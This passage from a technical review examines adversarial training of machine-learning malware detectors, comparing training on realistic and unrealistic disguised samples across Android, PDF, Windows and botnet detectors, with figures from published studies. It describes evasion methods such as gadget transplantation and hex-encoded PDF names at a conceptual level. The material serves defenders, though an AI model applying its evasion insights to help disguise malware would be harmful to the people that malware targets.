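A model with a low loss on all of U(z) therefore has a low loss on every real disguise, even if U(z) also contains many impossible vectors. The argument fails if U(z) leaves out some real disguises. It is also of little use if U(z) includes the vectors of benign programs, because the model then cannot reach a low loss without raising false alarms.

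Both problems can occur in the earlier three-feature example, where the malware is 110, the benign file is 001 and the attacker cannot change the first feature. If the training attack ignores that restriction and the defender retrains until the training data include everything the attack can produce, the result depends on how many features the attack may change.

| Training attack | Vectors labelled malicious | Result |
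|---|---|---|
| Changes at most one feature | 110, 010, 100, 111 | The rule "b or not c" fits the data, but the real disguise 101 evades it |
| Changes at most two features | All except 001 | The model catches every real disguise, but also flags any program with the vector 000, 010 or 011 |
| Changes any number of features | All eight | The benign file's vector, 001, has both labels |
| Uses only real transformations | 110, 111, 100, 101 | The rule "a" fits the data and catches every disguise |

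With a limit of two, training on the impossible examples gives complete protection, but it also causes false alarms on programs that don't perform the malicious action at all, such as one with the vector 000. With no limit, the attack turns the malware into an exact copy of the benign file, so no rule can fit both labels.

A defender can't avoid both problems just by adjusting the limit on how many features may change. Real attacks on Android detectors change 20 or more features at once, and a limit that high lets an unrestricted attack reach the feature vectors of many benign apps. Impossible examples also take up model capacity needed for real ones. A linear detector has a single weight for each feature, so lowering a weight to fit an attack that can't happen leaves less of that weight for detecting real malware.

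### Feature-space training against real attacks

The difference between training on valid examples and training on gradient-based ones was largest in AutoRobust. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also trained their antivirus classifier on gradient-based examples, then attacked it with the same kind of reinforcement-learning agent that they used to test AutoRobust. With 1,000 changes allowed, the agent evaded the original binary classifier 73.8% of the time and the gradient-trained one 72.2% of the time. Training on valid examples had reduced the rate to 0.0%. For the multiclass version, gradient-based training lowered the rate only from 100% to 99.5%.

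Training on the gradient-based examples did not visibly reduce ordinary accuracy, which was 99.1% for the binary classifier, compared with 99.0% before, but the examples were irrelevant to the attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the inverse mapping problem, and add that an attacker would have no reason to make some of the changes.

The comparison favours AutoRobust, because AutoRobust trained the classifier against the same kind of agent that later tested it. The two training methods also used different searches, so the difference of 72 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of using valid training examples alone.

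Defences based on counting changed features have a related weakness. SecSVM limits the weight of any single feature, so that an attacker has to change many of them to lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues found that their transplantation attack changed more features and evaded SecSVM with every app that the transplantation software could process without crashing.

*Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware* (2021) searches for sequences of real transformations that disguise many different programs, then uses the results to guide adversarial training. This limited a white-box attack on an Android detector to a success rate of about 20%. It also lowered the true positive rate, the share of malware caught, by about 3%, with false alarms held at 1%. The paper argues that real transformations reveal specific weaknesses, whereas training in feature space has to deal with large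 and often unconstrained regions.

### PDF detectors and conserved features

Tong and colleagues tested feature-space training on the same PDF detectors that they had retrained with EvadeML. Their feature-space attack starts from the vector x_M of a malicious file and looks for a vector x that minimises

$$f(x)+\lambda\,\lVert x-x_M\rVert_2^2,$$

where f is the malware score and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. The search picks a feature at random, changes it if that helps, and continues until no single change improves the result. It then repeats the process from several other starting points. Since this needs no sandbox, the attack could start from every malicious file in the training data instead of only 40.

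The table gives the share of 100 test files for which EvadeML failed to evade each detector. The fourth column refers to a modified feature-space attack.

| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space retraining | Feature-space retraining with conserved features fixed | Retraining with EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 100% | not tested | 96% |

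SL2013 and Hidost, which use the structure of a PDF, improved a lot with feature-space retraining but still did much worse than the versions retrained with real attacks. PDFRate-R, which uses content and metadata, did slightly better with feature-space examples than with real attacks. The difference of four files in 100 is too small to show that feature-space examples are better, but they were clearly good enough to stop EvadeML.

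Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of features, but the number of features may also contribute. PDFRate-R has 135 features and SL2013 has 6,087, and a search that changes one feature at a time can explore the smaller space more thoroughly.

The protection did reduce accuracy. Tong and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one. For PDFRate-R, the AUC was above 99.99% after retraining with EvadeML and just under 99% after feature-space retraining. This loss matters more than its size suggests because most of it occurred at false-alarm rates below 1.5%, where a malware detector has to operate.

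The fourth column of the table comes from a simple repair. Tong and colleagues define a conserved feature as one that an attacker cannot change by itself without breaking the malware. In PDF files that attack through embedded scripts, one such feature is the path /OpenAction/JS, which leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. They found eight conserved features for SL2013 and seven for Hidost, out of 961. They then ran the same feature-space attack with one added constraint,

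$$x_i=x_{M,i}\quad\text{for every conserved feature } i.$$

The attack could still change all the other features freely, so most of its examples probably corresponded to no real file. Yet fixing less than 1% of the features raised the resistance of SL2013 from 62% to 87% and that of Hidost from 70% to 100%. It also recovered much of the lost accuracy on ordinary files. In the three-feature example, the corresponding constraint fixes a and leaves exactly the four vectors that the real attacker can reach.

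The constraint probably helps because an unrestricted attack can remove the signs of malicious behaviour from an example that is still labelled "malicious". Training on such examples teaches the model to rely less on those signs, even though a real attacker has to leave them in place.

Finding the conserved features requires knowing what makes the malware work. Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to reduce SL2013 to its eight most useful features, and only three were conserved. The resulting detector was easy to evade. Many features that distinguish malware well, such as a missing author name, reflect the attacker's carelessness and are easy for the attacker to fix.

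Fixing only some of the conserved features can also make a detector easier to evade. When Tong and colleagues fixed only those related to JavaScript, SL2013 resisted every attack, but Hidost's resistance fell to 53%, lower than with no fixed features. A detector also can't rely on conserved features alone. One that used only SL2013's eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware even with a false-alarm rate of 4%.

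### Accuracy and protection on Android

Bostani and colleagues compared training on valid and invalid examples across several kinds of Android detector. They generated the invalid examples with projected gradient descent and JSMA, another gradient-based attack, whose examples usually fool the model by a smaller margin. The valid examples came from EvadeDroid and the transplantation attack from Pierazzi and colleagues. The table gives F1 scores on unmodified apps after training with three of the four attacks.

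| Classifier and features | No adversarial training | Projected gradient descent | JSMA | Transplantation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Drebin | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Linear, RAMDA | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
| Decision tree, Drebin | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
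| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |

Training on invalid examples badly damaged the linear detectors, while training on valid ones did them little harm. Bostani and colleagues attribute the damage to artificial overlaps between the two classes, the same problem as the benign vector with two labels. A neural network can bend its decision boundary around the invalid examples, so it lost at most 1.5 percentage points. Similarly, gradient-based training did not harm a neural network's accuracy in the AutoRobust results.

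The results on protection gave much less support for requiring valid examples. For the neural networks, the next table compares JSMA with a valid attack by the share of real attacks resisted, after subtracting any resistance due only to capping the attacker's changes.

| Features | Valid attack used in training | Resistance to transplantation: JSMA-trained | Resistance to transplantation: valid-trained | Resistance to EvadeDroid: JSMA-trained | Resistance to EvadeDroid: valid-trained |
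|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Transplantation | 59.3% | 63.6% | 48.6% | 0.5% |
| Drebin | EvadeDroid | 36.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 17.7% |
| RAMDA | Transplantation | 55.6% | 71.0% | 61.7% | 31.6% |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 59.6% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 85.5% |

With the Drebin features, training on transplantation attacks protected the network against transplantation but barely against EvadeDroid. Training on EvadeDroid was even worse, and protected less against EvadeDroid itself than training on JSMA did. With RAMDA's 379 features, the valid attacks did better in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the network trained on transplantation resisted only 31.6% of EvadeDroid's attacks, which contradicts Bostani and colleagues' conclusion that realistic attacks are superior for neural networks with such features.

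A likely explanation for the Drebin results is that these attacks used only a small part of what an attacker could do. Transplantation examples are valid but repetitive. JSMA isn't limited to a list of gadgets, so it may have reduced the network's reliance on a wider range of features, including some that EvadeDroid uses. If so, training on a broad set of impossible examples can protect against real attacks better than training on a narrow set of possible ones, particularly when there are thousands of features. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between 48.6% and 0.5% is hard to attribute to chance.

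### Training on broken files

Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, abandoned validity altogether. They trained the raw-byte detector MalConv on Windows files that in general could no longer run. Their method, GreedyBlock-training, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each byte of a file contributes to the verdict.
2. Select between one and five continuous blocks in the most important places and fill them with random bytes.
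3. Adjust those bytes up to ten times to raise the loss, using embeddings in the same way as the Kreuk attack.
4. Train on the result with the file's original label.

Unlike Kreuk's method, this one overwrites bytes that the program may need, though only in one file per batch. It also uses dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's inputs to zero during training so that the network cannot depend on just a few bytes.

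Lucas and colleagues tested the detectors with seven real attacks: IPR, plus Disp and Kreuk at three size limits each. They define robustness as one minus the success rate of the strongest attack. The other results in the table come from the earlier study by Lucas, Pai and colleagues. The last column gives the share of ordinary malware each detector caught at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Training | Robustness | Ordinary malware caught |
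|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.01 | 96% |
| IPR | 0.06 | 96% |
| Disp | 0.29 | 93% |
| Kreuk | 0.20 | 87% |
| IPR, Disp and Kreuk together | 0.67 | 91% |
| Greedy-training | 0.21 | 76% |
| GreedyBlock-training | 0.83 | 96% |

The abstract says that GreedyBlock-training produces detectors that are more robust by "+54% on average", without defining the average. The table makes it possible to reconstruct the figure. The five earlier training methods have a mean robustness of 0.286, and

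$$0.83-\frac{0.06+0.29+0.20+0.67+0.21}{5}=0.544.$$

The 54% is therefore the difference in percentage points between the best GreedyBlock detector and the mean of the five earlier methods. The same calculation for ordinary malware gives 7 points, which matches the abstract's "+7% on average". Several of the earlier methods trained against only one kind of attack, so they were bound to do badly when scored on the strongest of seven attacks. The gain over the best earlier method, which trained on all three kinds, is 16 points. The strongest attack succeeded 33% of the time against that detector and 17% against the GreedyBlock detector.

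Even the smaller gain is striking, because the detector trained on working programs had the advantage of training on the same attacks used in the test. But some of the gain may be due to chance, because Lucas and colleagues trained 375 GreedyBlock detectors with different settings and reported the one that did best on a set of 100 files. The best of so many results on a small test set tends to overstate how well a detector works. Dropout may also account for part of the gain.

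Greedy-training's examples are just as broken, but it scatters the changed bytes at random through the file instead of grouping them, and its robustness was only 0.21. Lucas and colleagues chose blocks because Disp and Kreuk also insert bytes in continuous runs. They also changed dropout, the number of altered files, the length of training and other things at the same time, so the difference in robustness can't be attributed to the shape of the changes alone. Still, training on files that don't work can evidently prepare a detector for files that do, provided the two look similar to the detector.

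### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, asked why unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, work in some cases and not in others. They studied three tasks and got a different result for each. To explain this, they compared how realistic and unrealistic attacks moved the same inputs, using two measures. The first was the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The second, aggressiveness, is the distance an attack moves an input divided by the distance to the nearest example that the model correctly places in the target class.

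**Text.** The classifiers sorted film reviews, tweets and news articles. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms, such as changing "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes letters, such as turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The table gives accuracy on inputs modified by TextFooler, with accuracy under PWWS in brackets.

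| Data | No adversarial training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% (12.2%) | 9.3% (19.6%) | 17.7% (27.5%) |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% (18.5%) | 19.2% (28.0%) | 43.2% (45.0%) |
| News | 16.1% (32.4%) | 17.3% (39.9%) | 26.1% (45.7%) |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but always less than training on synonyms. None of the classifiers had trained on PWWS, so the advantage of realistic examples against it doesn't depend on testing with the training attack. Training on four times as many misspelled examples brought no further improvement.

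However, this experiment is better evidence about plausibility than about validity. Anyone can type "pKorly", and a reader will still understand it, so the example is possible and its label is correct. Dyrmishi and colleagues call it unrealistic because it looks suspicious and a spelling checker can catch it. In their test, automatic correction removed 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples and 7.3% of the TextFooler ones.

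**Botnets.** A botnet is a network of hijacked computers. The detectors were meant to identify its traffic from statistics such as the number of connections and bytes sent. These statistics depend on one another. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, preserves such relations. Projected gradient descent was run without these constraints, and none of its examples satisfied them when checked.

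Training on the impossible examples nevertheless raised accuracy under FENCE to 100% for three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut. The Neris detector started at 0%, and training on FENCE itself also brought it to 100%. The Rbot and Virut detectors had already resisted 85% and 71% of the attacks. The impossible examples also harmed ordinary detection less than FENCE examples did. For Virut, the AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after training with projected gradient descent and to 71.9% after training with FENCE.

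The two attacks moved the data in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.97. Both relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A detector that has learned not to rely on that feature is protected from both attacks, whether or not the rest of the training vector is valid.

For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which modifies program files using a genetic search and checks in a sandbox that they still work. The detector was a random forest, and the examples for each training attack came from the same 1,500 pieces of malware.

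| Training examples | Accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|
| None | 76.3% |
| Projected gradient descent | 76.8% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 75.4% |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 75.8% |
| AIMED | 95.2% |

MoEvA2 is a genetic search over feature vectors. With its constraints switched on, all its examples satisfied the known relations between features, such as the one between the individual functions a program imports and their total number. The examples were still useless for training. They satisfied the constraints by changing almost nothing except the byte frequencies, whereas AIMED also changed many features that describe imported functions. Increasing the number of examples from the unrealistic attacks to 6,000 made no difference.

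The unrealistic changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.39 with AIMED's and were tiny, with an aggressiveness of about 0.02 compared with 42.26 for AIMED. The published table lists a standard deviation of zero for AIMED's aggressiveness and 629 for MoEvA2's. The second figure is impossible for a quantity that is never negative and averages 0.02, so the two entries are probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files may account for AIMED's high average. Projected gradient descent was also at a disadvantage because a random forest has no gradient to follow. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore generated those examples against a separate neural network, whose weaknesses the forest may not have shared.

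### Covering the directions that real attacks take

In these experiments, validity was a poor predictor of how much protection a training example gave. Invalid examples worked for botnets, PDFRate-R and MalConv, and valid ones failed on Drebin when the training attack was too repetitive. A better predictor is whether the training examples change the features in the same directions as real attacks, and by enough. The botnet attacks shared their most important feature, and the blocks used in GreedyBlock-training resemble the insertions that Disp and Kreuk make. In the Windows experiment, the feature-space attacks barely changed the features that AIMED changed most.

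Matching the average direction of real changes isn't enough to protect a classifier. DeepWordBug's changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with TextFooler's, as high as in the botnet case, yet training on them gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that DeepWordBug's examples clustered in a smaller part of the space. By their measure of spread, TextFooler's versions of positive film reviews were 72% more dispersed. A defender therefore needs examples that cover the whole range of real changes. No level of similarity is known to guarantee protection, since Dyrmishi and colleagues calculated these measures after the fact and for only a few pairs of attacks.

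Besides how well the training examples cover real attacks, it matters whether they change conserved features, which are the ones the malware cannot do without. Holding these features constant removed some examples from the training attack and still made the detectors stronger. Changing features that no attacker can change is harmful when those features are the best evidence of malice, and mostly harmless otherwise. A defender who wants to use feature-space examples because they are easy to generate should therefore identify the conserved features first.

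Valid examples remain the safer choice for a linear detector, or for one that has to keep false alarms very low, because unrealistic examples did the most damage in those cases. For a neural network, a defender can find out with fairly little effort whether unrealistic examples are good enough. Dyrmishi and colleagues advise trying a small number first, since in their experiments unrealistic examples that didn't help at a small scale didn't help at a larger one either. The defender still needs a realisable attack to test whether training on unrealistic examples has protected the model.

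## Attack strategies and transformations left out of training

A detector that resists the attacks it was trained on can still fail against an attacker who searches the same transformations differently or uses transformations missing from the defender's capability set C. If only the search differs, the successful disguise is still in the reachable set R_C(z), and the defender could have found it by searching better. A disguise that needs a new transformation lies outside R_C(z), so no search through C will produce it. McFadden and colleagues use the term "capability drift" for the growth of the attacker's capability set beyond the defender's.

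Many evaluations don't test against attack strategies or transformations left out of training. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), on detectors of malicious software packages, reports that adversarial training increased robustness up to 2.5 times, but the tests used the same set of transformations as the training. *Phantomware* criticises two earlier evaluations of malware defences for using the same attack strategies to generate both training and test samples.

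### A different search through the same gadgets

McFadden and colleagues adversarially trained two versions of each of seven Android detectors. They trained one on disguised apps from REPLICANT, the reinforcement-learning agent, and the other on disguised apps from APG, the greedy search that adds the most effective gadgets first. They then attacked both versions with both methods. All the attacks used the same list of gadgets and had white-box access.

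The detectors used Drebin features and went through 15 rounds of attack and retraining. The test malware came from the two years after each detector's training period. Each figure for a single detector in the table is an average over 20 hardened models, from ten random seeds for each of two training periods. RAMDA here means a neural network published with the feature list of the same name, and HCC is a neural network that learns to group similar apps.

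| Detector | REPLICANT-trained: REPLICANT's success | REPLICANT-trained: APG's success | APG-trained: REPLICANT's success | APG-trained: APG's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
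| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The effect of a new strategy is clearest for the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD. After they were trained on APG's examples, APG evaded them at most 19.6% of the time, but REPLICANT evaded all three more than three-quarters of the time with the same gadgets. A defender who tested them only with APG would have missed this weakness and judged the training a success.

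APG still evaded the linear SVM every time after 15 rounds of training on APG's own examples, so the attacker didn't need a new strategy. This is probably because each round reduced the detector's reliance on the features APG had just used, and APG then switched to the next-best gadgets. Drebin has thousands of gadgets, so 15 rounds may have been far too few.

For DeepDrebin, the choice of training attack made little difference. Training HCC on REPLICANT's examples protected it fairly well against REPLICANT but not against APG, which still succeeded 51.2% of the time. When HCC was trained on APG's examples instead, APG succeeded 46.6% of the time. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, and neither method did much to protect HCC from APG. REPLICANT applies one policy to every app, while APG ranks the gadgets separately for each app. If the best gadgets for evading HCC vary a lot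 between apps, that could explain why APG, the simpler attack, did better.

The HCC result is also a reason to test a hardened detector with more than one search and judge it by the worst result. Taking the more successful of the two attackers for each detector gives a mean success rate of 16.6% after training on REPLICANT and 65.7% after training on APG. Both are lower bounds, because an untested attack could succeed more often.

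Training on REPLICANT's examples reduced both attackers' success at a similar pace over the 15 rounds, whereas training on APG's examples reduced REPLICANT's success more slowly than APG's. McFadden and colleagues say REPLICANT's examples work better because they are more varied and cover more attack paths than APG's repetitive choices.

This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity. In a smaller trial, REPLICANT produced about 16,000 different disguised apps in the first round and about 52,000 over all 15 rounds. Training detectors on equal numbers of examples from each attack would give a cleaner comparison.

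Some indirect evidence suggests that variety matters more than the number of examples. *Phantomware* describes a detector that had seen only five examples of a malware family called Vflooder and caught one of ten later variants. After fine-tuning on five disguised programs from one attack, it caught all ten. Fine-tuning on 49 programs from another attack was less effective. But the test used only ten programs, and they were ordinary later variants, not disguises designed to evade the retrained detector.

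### Gadgets missing from the defender's list

To test capability drift, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors against only half of the gadgets on their list. They then ran each attack six times. The attacker had the same half as the defender in the first run and gained another tenth of the full list in each later run, until it had every gadget.

With only the defender's half of the gadgets, REPLICANT evaded the detectors trained on its own examples 8.7% of the time, but this rose to 91.3% when it used the full list. With that same full list, it evaded the main experiment's detectors, which had trained against all the gadgets, only 9.9% of the time. The training method was the same in both cases, so nearly all the protection depended on whether the defender had trained against the gadgets the attacker used.

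REPLICANT's success against detectors trained on APG's examples rose from 49.5% when the defender knew all the attacker's gadgets to 96.1% when the attacker had twice as many. The advantage of training on more varied examples therefore fell from 40.8 percentage points to 4.9.

A small example suggests why robustness can disappear like this. Suppose most harmless apps have two features, c and d, and malware performs an action a that a few harmless apps also perform. A linear detector adds 1 to the score for a, subtracts 2 for c and flags any app with a score above zero. Malware with a alone scores 1 and is flagged, so the attacker adds c to lower the score to −1.

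After retraining on that disguise, the detector no longer subtracts points for c. It must still accept harmless apps that perform a, so it may subtract 2 for d instead. Malware disguised with c then scores 1 and is caught. But if the attacker finds a gadget that adds d, the score is −1 again. The training has moved the weakness to a feature that the defender's gadgets couldn't change. McFadden and colleagues didn't report the detectors' weights, so this is only a probable explanation of their result.

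Doubling the attacker's list is a large change, and a white-box attacker is well placed to exploit it. Real drift may be slower. But the new gadgets, like the old ones, were code copied from harmless apps. An attacker who started hiding features, as Scano and colleagues do, would depart further from the training examples than this test did.

### PDF detectors that had learned to resist EvadeML

Tong and colleagues retrained PDF detectors until EvadeML almost always failed, then tried other attacks on them. In Mimicry+, the attacker knows which features the detector uses. The attack takes the 30 PDFs the detector scores as most benign, copies their features into the malicious file by injecting content, and keeps the results that still behave maliciously in the sandbox. MalGAN trains one neural network to imitate the detector and another to add features to malicious files until the imitation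 classifies them as benign.

Reverse Mimicry starts with a benign PDF and inserts a malicious script into it. Tong and colleagues used 376 such files from earlier research after checking them in the sandbox. They also designed a custom attack on PDFRate that writes names such as /JavaScript in hexadecimal code. The PDF standard allows this spelling, but the software that extracted PDFRate's features didn't recognise it.

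The table compares the EvadeML-trained detectors with ones trained on feature-space examples. For detectors that used yes-or-no features, the feature-space training held fixed the conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware.

| Attack | Detectors trained on EvadeML | Detectors trained on feature-space examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate-R missed most of the disguised files | Both versions of PDFRate held up |
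| MalGAN | 0% resistance in most cases | 100% resistance in every case |
| Reverse Mimicry | Most detectors failed | More resistant than detectors using conserved features alone |
| Custom attack | PDFRate-R resisted 30% | PDFRate-R resisted 100%; the yes-or-no version resisted 98% |

EvadeML took all its objects from three benign PDFs, so the detectors learned to withstand only a narrow range of insertions. This explains the results for MalGAN, which may seem surprising because MalGAN only adds features, while EvadeML can insert, delete and replace objects. A capability set therefore includes the material that the attacker can insert as well as the operations for inserting it.

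MalGAN is imperfect evidence because it altered feature vectors and never built PDFs. Tong and colleagues count it as realisable because an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a file. MalGAN also resembles the feature-space attack used in training, which may have helped the detectors that resisted it. The results for Mimicry+ are more convincing because that attack produced real files that passed the sandbox check.

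Feature-space training probably did better because its examples could alter every feature except the conserved ones, including in ways that EvadeML never tried. It even helped against the custom attack, which hid the conserved features. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of this disguised malware, while the retrained yes-or-no version of PDFRate could still use its other features. A defender could also stop the custom attack by decoding the names before extracting features.

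Reverse Mimicry is harder to anticipate because it starts from a benign file, so its results may lie outside the reachable set of every malicious file in the training data. Some of the inserted scripts were also in parts of the PDF that SL2013 and Hidost don't record, and a detector retrained on the same features still can't find malicious content that those features leave out. Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on a PDF's structure may be inherently difficult to harden.

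### When protection carries over between attacks

Lucas and colleagues got more encouraging results in their byte-level experiments, published in 2023. They attacked each version of MalConv with all three of their methods, including those left out of its training. The table gives attack success rates after one full pass through the training data. The Disp and IPR rows are averages over models trained with different numbers of attack iterations.

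| Attack used in training | Disp success | IPR success | Kreuk success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% |
| Disp | 14% | 15% | 65% |
| IPR | 81% | 10% | 83% |
| Kreuk | 66% | 16% | 30% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% |

Disp moves instructions and fills the gaps, while IPR rewrites instructions in place. Training on Disp protected the detector from IPR almost as well as training on IPR did, but training on IPR gave little protection against the other attacks. In the best case, training on one attack reduced another's success by 65% of its original value.

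Lucas and colleagues attribute these effects to shared techniques. Disp rearranges code, much as IPR does, and like Kreuk it inserts blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the detector. Results with different numbers of iterations support this explanation. Training on Disp with one iteration, which leaves little time to optimise the inserted bytes, reduced IPR's success from 26% to 19% but Kreuk's only from 84% to 79%. With ten iterations, Kreuk's success fell to 55%.

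Training a detector on one attack doesn't always protect it against others, and can even make another attack more successful. When the detector trained on IPR with ten iterations, the success rate of Kreuk's attack rose from 84% to 89%. The increase is small, but it means a defender can't assume that extra training examples won't weaken the detector against other attacks.

An attacker may also apply more of the same transformations than were used in training. This made little difference for Disp. Detectors trained only on files enlarged by 1% missed 20% of Disp attacks, averaged over size limits of 1, 3 and 5%, while detectors trained with all three limits missed 16%.

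In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found much less transfer between two very different attacks. Their detectors convert a Windows program into an image, which a neural network then classifies. MalGuise changes the program by redirecting some function calls through added code that also contains instructions that do nothing. The other attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image's pixels directly.

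Training on MalGuise reduced MalGuise's average success rate from 13% to between 3% and 5%, but projected gradient descent still evaded the detectors trained this way every time. Training on projected gradient descent gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the "model-threat pairing", not on the model alone. They explain that the gradient attack changes every pixel slightly, while MalGuise changes a few places in the file.

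The failure against altered images matters little in practice, since an attacker has to deliver a program. The failure in the other direction matters more, because a defender might train on altered images to save time. The evidence for that failure is limited, because MalGuise succeeded only 13% of the time before any hardening, compared with more than 90% against MalConv.

The scale of the changes also mattered far more here than for Disp. Li and colleagues trained detectors on small pixel changes, then let the attacker make changes four times as large. Even the most robust version failed 70% of the time at a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms. A version trained on the larger changes failed 9% of the time.

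### Preparing for unknown attacks

Training on a more varied search is a well-tested defence against attackers who use the same transformations but a different strategy. After training on REPLICANT, six of the seven Android detectors kept both attackers' success rates at or below 17.2%. But training on varied attacks within the defender's capability set did almost nothing to stop an attacker with twice as many gadgets.

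Training on several attacks at once can make a detector resistant to more of them. Lucas and colleagues divided the training examples evenly between Disp, IPR and Kreuk without increasing their total number. The resulting detector was more resistant to Kreuk than the best detector trained on Kreuk alone. It was slightly less resistant to Disp and IPR than the best specialised detectors, which let through 5% and 6% of those attacks respectively. Lucas and colleagues therefore suggest combining specialised detectors, but they didn't test this. If the combination flagged a file whenever any detector did, three detectors with false-alarm rates of 0.1% each could have a combined rate of up to 0.3%.

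The three-attack detector resisted 49% of attacks that used transformations left out of its training, such as renaming a program's sections, adding new ones and breaking its checksum, compared with 23% for the original detector. Training on several attacks therefore gave some protection against new transformations, though about half of the attacks still succeeded. Some of these transformations occasionally break programs, so some of the successful attacks may have been harmless.

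A defender can also add transformations to C before any attacker is known to use them. McFadden and colleagues showed in their drift test how much this can help if the additions are the right ones, but they didn't test whether a longer list helps against gadgets still missing from it. Tong and colleagues' feature-space training comes closer to such a test. It covers every change to the features that aren't conserved, so the defender doesn't have to list transformations, and it held up against several attacks on PDF detectors.

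Another approach is to restrict how the detector can use its features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes a detector based on features that an attacker can't arbitrarily modify, however many transformations they apply. It processes the features, then computes a score that never falls when one of the processed values rises. If an attacker can only raise those values, no gadget can lower the score, whether or not the defender has seen it. The guarantee fails if the attacker can lower a value, for example by hiding an API call. The paper's software, ERDALT, learns the processing step from examples of attacks, so the guarantee may not hold for attacks unlike those examples.

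McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders have to keep updating their training as attackers gain capabilities. Their test of monthly updating doesn't show how well this would work, because the attackers kept their original policies and gained no new gadgets. A defender would first have to discover the new transformation, perhaps from malware caught by another security tool, then add it to C and retrain. It is still an open question how much malware would get through in the meantime and how many rounds the detector would need to recover.

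## Costs in computing time, accuracy and upkeep

Defenders who want to keep up with attackers have to repeat the attack and the retraining, so the time each round takes limits how often they can do it. Most of that time goes into generating the adversarial examples, which takes much longer than fitting the classifier to them.

### Editing reports instead of running programs

AutoRobust's agent needs the classifier's score after every change. With real malware, the defender would have to build the modified program, run it in the sandbox for 150 seconds and classify the new report each time. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated how many hours this would take for m modifications per round and i rounds:

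$$T = m\times i\times\frac{150}{3600}.$$

With 15 rounds of 50,000 modifications, T is 31,250 hours, or about three and a half years. With 200,000 modifications per round, it is 125,000 hours, or just over 14 years. Editing the reports directly took 45 hours on average.

The estimate assumes that only one program runs at a time. The researchers' server had 32 processor cores and each virtual machine used four, so eight machines could have run at once. That would reduce the estimate to between five months and just under two years, which is still far too long for a detector that needs regular retraining.

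The defender can edit reports instead of programs because the classifier takes only reports as input. An attacker has to deliver a working program, so this shortcut assumes that each edited report matches the one the modified program would have produced. In AutoRobust, that report is fairly easy to predict because reports list each entry once and in no particular order. If they recorded the order of calls, the defender would also have to work out where each new call belonged.

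McFadden and colleagues make a similar assumption when they compute each gadget's effect on the features in advance. They hardened 560 detectors over 8,400 rounds of attack and retraining, which would hardly have been feasible without this shortcut.

A defender could check the assumption on a sample and still save most of the time. The defender would have to build 300 disguised programs, instead of hundreds of thousands, and run them in the sandbox, which would take 12.5 hours. If all 300 reports matched their edited versions, the true error rate would probably be below 1%.

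### Building modified executables

This shortcut isn't available for detectors that read raw bytes, because the classifier's input is the program file itself. The defender has to produce the modified file, but doesn't have to run it. Lucas and colleagues (2024) measured how long producing it takes when the attack may use up to 200 iterations.

| Attack | Average time per example |
|---|---|
| Kreuk | About 5 seconds |
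| Disp | 487 seconds |
| IPR | 908 seconds |

Disp and IPR take much longer because they have to analyse the program's code.

One pass through the training data requires about 220,000 adversarial examples. The original IPR software took an average of 4,424 seconds per file, so a pass would have taken about 31 years on one machine. In their 2023 experiments, Lucas and colleagues limited the training attacks to ten iterations or fewer. They also fixed faults that had made some attacks run for days. These fixes reduced the average time for IPR with five iterations from 2,116 seconds to 132, and for Disp from 233 seconds to 63.

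They then divided the work among more than 140 workers on thirteen servers. Each worker was a program that fetched a file and the latest version of the detector, carried out the attack and returned the result. A pass that would have taken several months now took between one and ten days.

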